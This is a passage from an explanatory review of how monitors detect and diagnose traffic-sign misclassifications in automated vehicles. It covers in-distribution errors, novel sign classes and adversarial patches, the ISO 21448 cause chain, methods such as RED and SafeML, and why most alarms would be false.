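The survey calls in-distribution errors "generalization errors". It doesn't define the ticks, which aren't measured detection rates. The ticks follow a review of published methods, so the three ticks may partly reflect a large number of papers on OOD detection from internal values.

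The measured results support the survey's view that internal values are useful for detecting OOD inputs, but not its ratings for in-distribution errors. For those errors, the survey gives internal values two ticks and outputs one, but in direct comparisons plain confidence (an output) usually beat feature distances (internal values). For attacks, the survey again gives internal values more ticks than inputs, but in Gasimov's tests on GTSRB, the flow that used only pixels detected the strongest attack better than the Mahalanobis distance did.

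Detectors in the same location group can also perform very differently. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow both take the image as input, but the flow detected Gasimov's attacks much better. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk and recommend combining several. Only one of the 16 methods in their overview targets all three types. It is a 2023 system for traffic signs that combines the outputs of several monitors.

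## Telling the types apart and responding to each

An alarm indicates that a prediction may be wrong, but not why. The cause matters because a blurred sign may become readable a moment later, waiting won't help with a sign the classifier never learned, and an attack may also mislead the car's backup. Some monitors can partly identify the cause, but there is little evidence that they can do so on traffic signs. Attacks are also likely to be so rare among alarms that even an accurate diagnostic step would usually be wrong when it reported an attack.

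### How ISO 21448 describes a failure

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a car is broken but one of its functions isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers call this field SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". A misread sign is a typical case, since the camera and network may both be working as designed.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain the standard's chain of cause and effect with the example of a car approaching a stop sign:

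- The triggering condition is the circumstance that sets off the failure, such as an adversarial patch in the scene.
- The functional insufficiency is the weakness that the patch exposes, here the network's sensitivity to small changes in the image.
- The output insufficiency is the wrong result, a missed stop sign.
- The hazardous behaviour is what the car then does, which is to drive on without stopping.

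A misclassification does not always make the car behave wrongly. If a car meets a new kind of sign that requires it to stop, and the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

Very different triggering conditions can also lead to the same wrong output, as in these three cases:

| | In-distribution error | Novel class | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Glare on an "80" sign | A "40" sign | A patch on an "80" sign |
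| Functional insufficiency | Too few images with glare in training | No class for "40" | Sensitivity to deliberate changes |
| Output insufficiency | "30" | "30" | "30" |
| Possible hazardous behaviour | Sudden braking on a fast road | Driving slightly too slowly | Sudden braking on a fast road |

Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers therefore need to know what caused a wrong output, because each cause may need a different remedy. More photographs of signs in glare would help with the errors in the first column but do little against the patch. For attacks, Abrecht and colleagues suggest adversarial training or combining several sensors.

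*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for applying ISO 21448 even to AI components rated "QM" (quality management). This rating, from the older standard on electronic faults, is for parts that need no special safety measures.

### Which errors disappear in later frames

An error in a single frame rarely endangers anyone. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which refines the ISO 21448 model, therefore defines a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour. The errors don't have to be consecutive, because several short periods in which the system misses an object can be as dangerous as one long period of the same total length.

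The danger therefore depends on whether an error repeats across frames. In the GTSRB test by Groß and colleagues, the error rate was 7.89% for single frames and still 3.69% for a majority vote over ten frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the vote could fail only when at least five of the ten frames were wrong, which would happen in about 0.05% of cases. The actual failure rate was more than 60 times as high.

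Groß and colleagues attribute this to conditions that stay the same or change slowly as the car approaches the sign. Their test partly imposed such conditions, because most of the simulated damage, such as dirt on the lens, stayed constant within each series, and only motion blur and artificial backlight could change from frame to frame. Real series can show the same tendency, though, as with the over-exposed sign in the GTSRB competition.

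An in-distribution error is likely to disappear in later frames if the sign was too small or briefly blurred, but less likely to if the cause is glare or dirt. If the sign belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, no later frame can produce the right label. The predicted label may jump between known classes or settle on one of them, and if it settles, voting across frames reinforces the error.

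An attack can produce an even steadier error, as the altered logos in the *DARTS* experiments did, so a steady label is weak evidence that the label is right.

A label that changes between video frames is a useful warning, and *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists consistency over time among the checks that can reveal errors. But these changes don't identify the cause. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may detect even an ordinary object only now and then, or with widely varying confidence, when the video barely changes.

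### Matching the response to the cause

If a car knew the cause of an alarm, it could respond as follows.

| Cause | What later frames are likely to show | Response in the car | Follow-up by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or blurred familiar sign | The right label | Wait for more frames | Usually none |
| Familiar sign with glare or dirt | Often the same error | Use another source, such as a map | Collect similar training images |
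| Novel class | Never the right label | Treat the sign as unknown | Label the images and add the class |
| Attack | Possibly the same error with high confidence | Use a source the attacker hasn't altered | Inspect the sign and keep the images |

A monitor's design can include a response to novel classes. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Lukina and colleagues, tested on GTSRB and other datasets, that compares an image's feature values with clusters formed in training. A person labels the images that don't fit, and the system then updates both the network and the monitor. This helps the next time a car encounters the sign, but a person can't label an image in the few seconds before the car passes the sign.

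Some unfamiliar inputs are easier to identify from the car's location than from the image. The uncertainty wrapper of Groß and colleagues can use GPS to check whether the car has left the country it was designed for, although they omitted this check from their GTSRB test. The check could show that a "30" sign is British and therefore in miles per hour.

Attacks are the hardest case because the backup may fail too. A second network that reads the same camera image may be vulnerable to the same patch, especially if it was trained on the same photographs. Other sensors help only if they can read the sign, and radar can't read printed digits. A sticker can't affect a map with stored speed limits, but the map can be out of date or lack a temporary limit at roadworks.

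An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. In the *HALO* experiments, small changes made OOD detectors reject normal signs. If every alarm makes the car slow down, an attacker can slow traffic without causing any sign to be misread. The response therefore has to be safe even when someone triggers it on purpose.

### Several monitors and a meta-model

Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, built a traffic sign monitor around the terms of ISO 21448. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, it combines several monitors that target different functional insufficiencies, including insufficient robustness, interpretability and uncertainty. A meta-model, a second model that takes the monitors' outputs as input, then predicts the triggering condition, which is the cause of the failure. In principle, this gives more information than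 an ordinary alarm.

In the monitored system, a YOLOv2 network finds the signs in a street scene and a five-layer network classifies them. Hacker and Seewig tested the monitor on GTSRB, on the related German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB), which contains whole street scenes, and on simulated 3D driving scenarios they generated.

The monitors examine adversarial perturbations, confidence scores and saliency maps. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, explain how this monitor works:

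1. It covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the classifier's output changes.
2. It combines these changes into a map of the whole image.
3. It computes the Euclidean distance between this map and a stored map for the sign category.

A simplified example with three regions shows what such a monitor might detect. Suppose covering the left digit of a normal "30" sign lowers the probability of "30" by 0.8, while covering either the right digit or the border lowers it by 0.1. The stored map is then (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

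| Image read as "30" | Left digit | Right digit | Border | Distance from stored map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred "80" sign | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Novel "40" sign | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "80" sign with a patch on its border | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The patch stands out because the prediction depends on the wrong part of the sign. If the prediction's confidence is also high, a meta-model could learn to associate this combination with an attack. The blurred "80" and the novel "40" both produce normal saliency maps, since the network relies on the digit, as it should. If the confidence of these two predictions is also similar, the meta-model has little information for telling them apart.

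Occlusion maps also require a lot of computation. Covering each cell of an 8 × 8 grid means running the classifier 64 more times for each crop. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe balancing computation and performance as a major challenge for such monitors, which mustn't take too long or use up the main system's resources.

Schotschneider and colleagues don't report detection rates for any of the three types of failure the system targets, or how often the meta-model identified the right cause. Their summary therefore offers an example of how to design a diagnostic monitor for traffic signs, but no evidence that the diagnosis is accurate.

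To name causes, a meta-model would also need labelled examples of each one, and new kinds of attack would be missing from them.

### A detection score with a variance

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, try to tell causes apart with two numbers instead of several monitors. Their detector, RED, corrects the classifier's confidence and estimates the uncertainty of the corrected value, without changing the classifier.

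For training, each image gets a target c of 1 if the classifier read it correctly and 0 if it didn't. RED learns to predict the residual, which is the target minus the confidence ĉ:

r = c − ĉ

When the classifier's confidence is 0.9, the residual is −0.9 if the image was misread and 0.1 if it was read correctly. For a new image, RED adds the predicted residual to the confidence, so a high RED score means the prediction is probably right. Most scores in this field are instead higher for more suspicious inputs.

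RED predicts the residual with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates a value from similar training examples. It also gives a variance, which is large if there are few similar examples. Two examples count as similar if both their inputs and their class probabilities are close. With a single training example, the formulas reduce to

predicted residual = k × r / (1 + σ²)

variance = 1 − k² / (1 + σ²)

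where k is the similarity between the new image and the training example, from 0 to 1, and σ² allows for noise. Suppose the training example is the misread image with a residual of −0.9, σ² is 0.1, and the classifier labels two new images with a confidence of 0.95.

| Similarity to the misread image | Predicted residual | RED score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.65 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

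An image that resembles a known error gets a much lower score. If an image resembles nothing in the training data, its score stays close to the original confidence, but the variance is high. A low score with a low variance suggests an in-distribution error, while a high variance suggests an out-of-distribution or adversarial input, whatever the score.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested this on 125 small datasets from many fields, none of them about traffic signs. Their OOD inputs were random numbers on the same scale as the real data. Their adversarial inputs simulated tiny changes to training examples that make the classifier wrong with the highest possible confidence. RED was not trained on either kind of input.

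The variance detected OOD inputs significantly better than confidence did on 101 datasets and significantly worse on 9. For adversarial inputs, it was better on 122 datasets and never significantly worse. Confidence was no better than guessing on adversarial inputs, as expected from the test design. The variance also beat RED's own score on most datasets for both kinds of input, which supports the idea that the two carry different information.

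The evidence from images is more limited. When a CIFAR-10 network received pictures of house numbers, the variance detected them with an average precision of 86.3%, compared with 83.0% for confidence. For ordinary errors on CIFAR-10, RED's score raised the average precision from 47.1% to 49.9% with one network and from 48.8% to 52.5% with another. Qiu and Miikkulainen report no tests on adversarial images.

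An attack on images might also go undetected by RED's variance, because for images RED used the classifier's logits as input instead of the pixels. If an attacker produced logits like those of a real sign, they would resemble the logits of many training examples, and the variance would be low. The variance would also be low for a novel "40" sign with the logits of a "30".

Even when the variance works, it puts OOD and adversarial inputs in the same group. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest adding a third number, such as the ratio of input similarity to output similarity. This could work because an attacked sign has almost the same pixels as a normal sign but very different class probabilities, while a photograph of a cat differs in both. RED would have to use the pixels, however, because the logits and class probabilities contain nearly the same information.

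RED also can't learn from a classifier that makes no errors on its training and validation images. Sign classifiers often make almost none, so engineers would have to set aside enough images for the classifier to get some wrong.

### From a distribution test to a driving decision

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a monitor to the decisions of a simulated vehicle in a platoon, a group of automated vehicles that closely follow a human-driven one. A small network trained on GTSRB reads the speed limits, and the statistical test SafeML checks each image.

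SafeML compares the pixel values of the image with those of the training images from the predicted class, separately for red, green and blue. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one set of values into the other. For example, the distance between the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.3. To judge whether a distance is unusual, SafeML computes a p-value from many random samples:

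p = share of samples at least as far from the training images as the new image is

By the paper's formula, SafeML flags the image as OOD if p is 0.01 or lower for any of the three colours, but one sentence in the paper requires all three to deviate.

The flag goes to a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The network's other inputs include the predicted speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensor readings. It outputs a probability for each of six states, from S0 ("fully safe") to S5 ("critical ML failure"). In S5, the vehicle stops relying on the classifier and falls back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

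The table shows the probabilities of three of the six states in four of the published cases.

| SafeML flag | Speed (km/h) | Predicted limit (km/h) | Fully safe (S0) | Elevated risk (S3) | Critical ML failure (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 70 | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| No | 90 | 60 | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
| Yes | 40 | 60 | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Yes | 90 | 60 | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

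The outcome depends largely on the flag. S5 was the most likely state in all eight flagged cases, even when the speed, distance and sensors gave no cause for concern. In two of them, the classifier had classified an "80" sign correctly and the flag was a false alarm.

The flag can be useful when it is right. When the classifier had misread the sign and the vehicle was exceeding the real limit, the most likely state without SafeML was still "fully safe", at 42.5%.

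The result is much less convincing as a diagnosis. Arshadizadeh and colleagues took misclassified images from the GTSRB test set and treated them as possible OOD inputs. One was a dark, partly hidden "70" sign that the classifier labelled "60". These images come from the same source as the training images, so the mistakes are in-distribution errors, and flagging them as OOD misidentifies the cause. S5 also covers both OOD and adversarial inputs, so the vehicle can't tell from S5 alone which type it has met.

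The paper reports no tests on attacks, and SafeML may well miss some of them. A digital attack that raises some pixel values and lowers others by the same small amount barely changes their overall distribution. SafeML might also flag many normal signs, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than its class as a whole. The study concentrated on misclassified images and gives no false alarm rate to check this.

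Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard the fallback after a false alarm as non-disruptive. That depends on how often it happens.

### Why most alarms would be false

A hypothetical car passes 100,000 signs and sign-like objects. The classifier makes 1,000 in-distribution errors and misreads 500 OOD inputs, and 5 signs carry successful attacks. The monitor catches 95% of each kind of failure and rejects 5% of the correct predictions.

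| | Number | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 98,495 | 4,925 | 77.5% |
| In-distribution errors | 1,000 | 950 | 15.0% |
| Misread OOD inputs | 500 | 475 | 7.5% |
| Attacks | 5 | About 5 | 0.07% |
| Total | 100,000 | About 6,350 | 100% |

Only about 22% of the alarms are real, and fewer than one in 1,000 comes from an attack. A car that entered a fallback mode at every alarm would do so unnecessarily at about one sign in 20, which drivers would probably find disruptive.

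Now suppose a second step tries to name the cause of each alarm, and that it recognises 95% of the attacks and mislabels only 1% of the other alarms as attacks. It would report about 68 attacks, of which 4 or 5 would be real, so 93% of its attack reports would be wrong. For half of its attack reports to be right, it could mislabel only about one in 1,400 of the other alarms. None of the studies above comes close to showing such accuracy on traffic signs.

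Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about 74% of the alarms real, but attacks would still cause only 0.25% of them.

Separating in-distribution errors from OOD inputs is more realistic, because the monitor catches only twice as many in-distribution errors as OOD inputs. A step that sorted 90% of each kind correctly would be right in 82% of the cases it labelled OOD. But it would also have to sort the 4,925 false alarms, and if it labelled just 10% of those as OOD, that figure would fall to 42%. A diagnostic step therefore needs "nothing is wrong" as a possible answer and has to be good at recognising when it applies.

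A car shouldn't need to know the cause of an alarm before it responds. It can initially treat every alarm the same way, by not acting on the new label, relying on the last confirmed speed limit or a map, and checking the next frames. If the alarm clears, the car can accept the later prediction, and if not, it can keep using the old limit or the map and save the images. This works less well for a possible stop sign, because ignoring the label could be dangerous and the car may have to slow down while it checks.

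Engineers can look for the cause afterwards, when they have more time and information. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 already requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed DNN-GP, a tool that can help engineers diagnose several types of fault by interpreting a network's internal values, and they criticise earlier tools for not generalising across fault types.

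Engineers could also compare alarms from different cars. If one car raises alarms at many signs, that suggests a dirty lens or a faulty camera, while alarms from many cars at the same sign suggest something unusual about the sign. The comparison is especially useful for detecting attacks, which aren't spread randomly over the 100,000 signs. If 100 cars pass an attacked sign, the monitor in the example would raise about 95 alarms there, compared with an average of 5 at a normal sign. But a faded or novel sign could produce a similar cluster, so someone would still have to look at the images or the sign.
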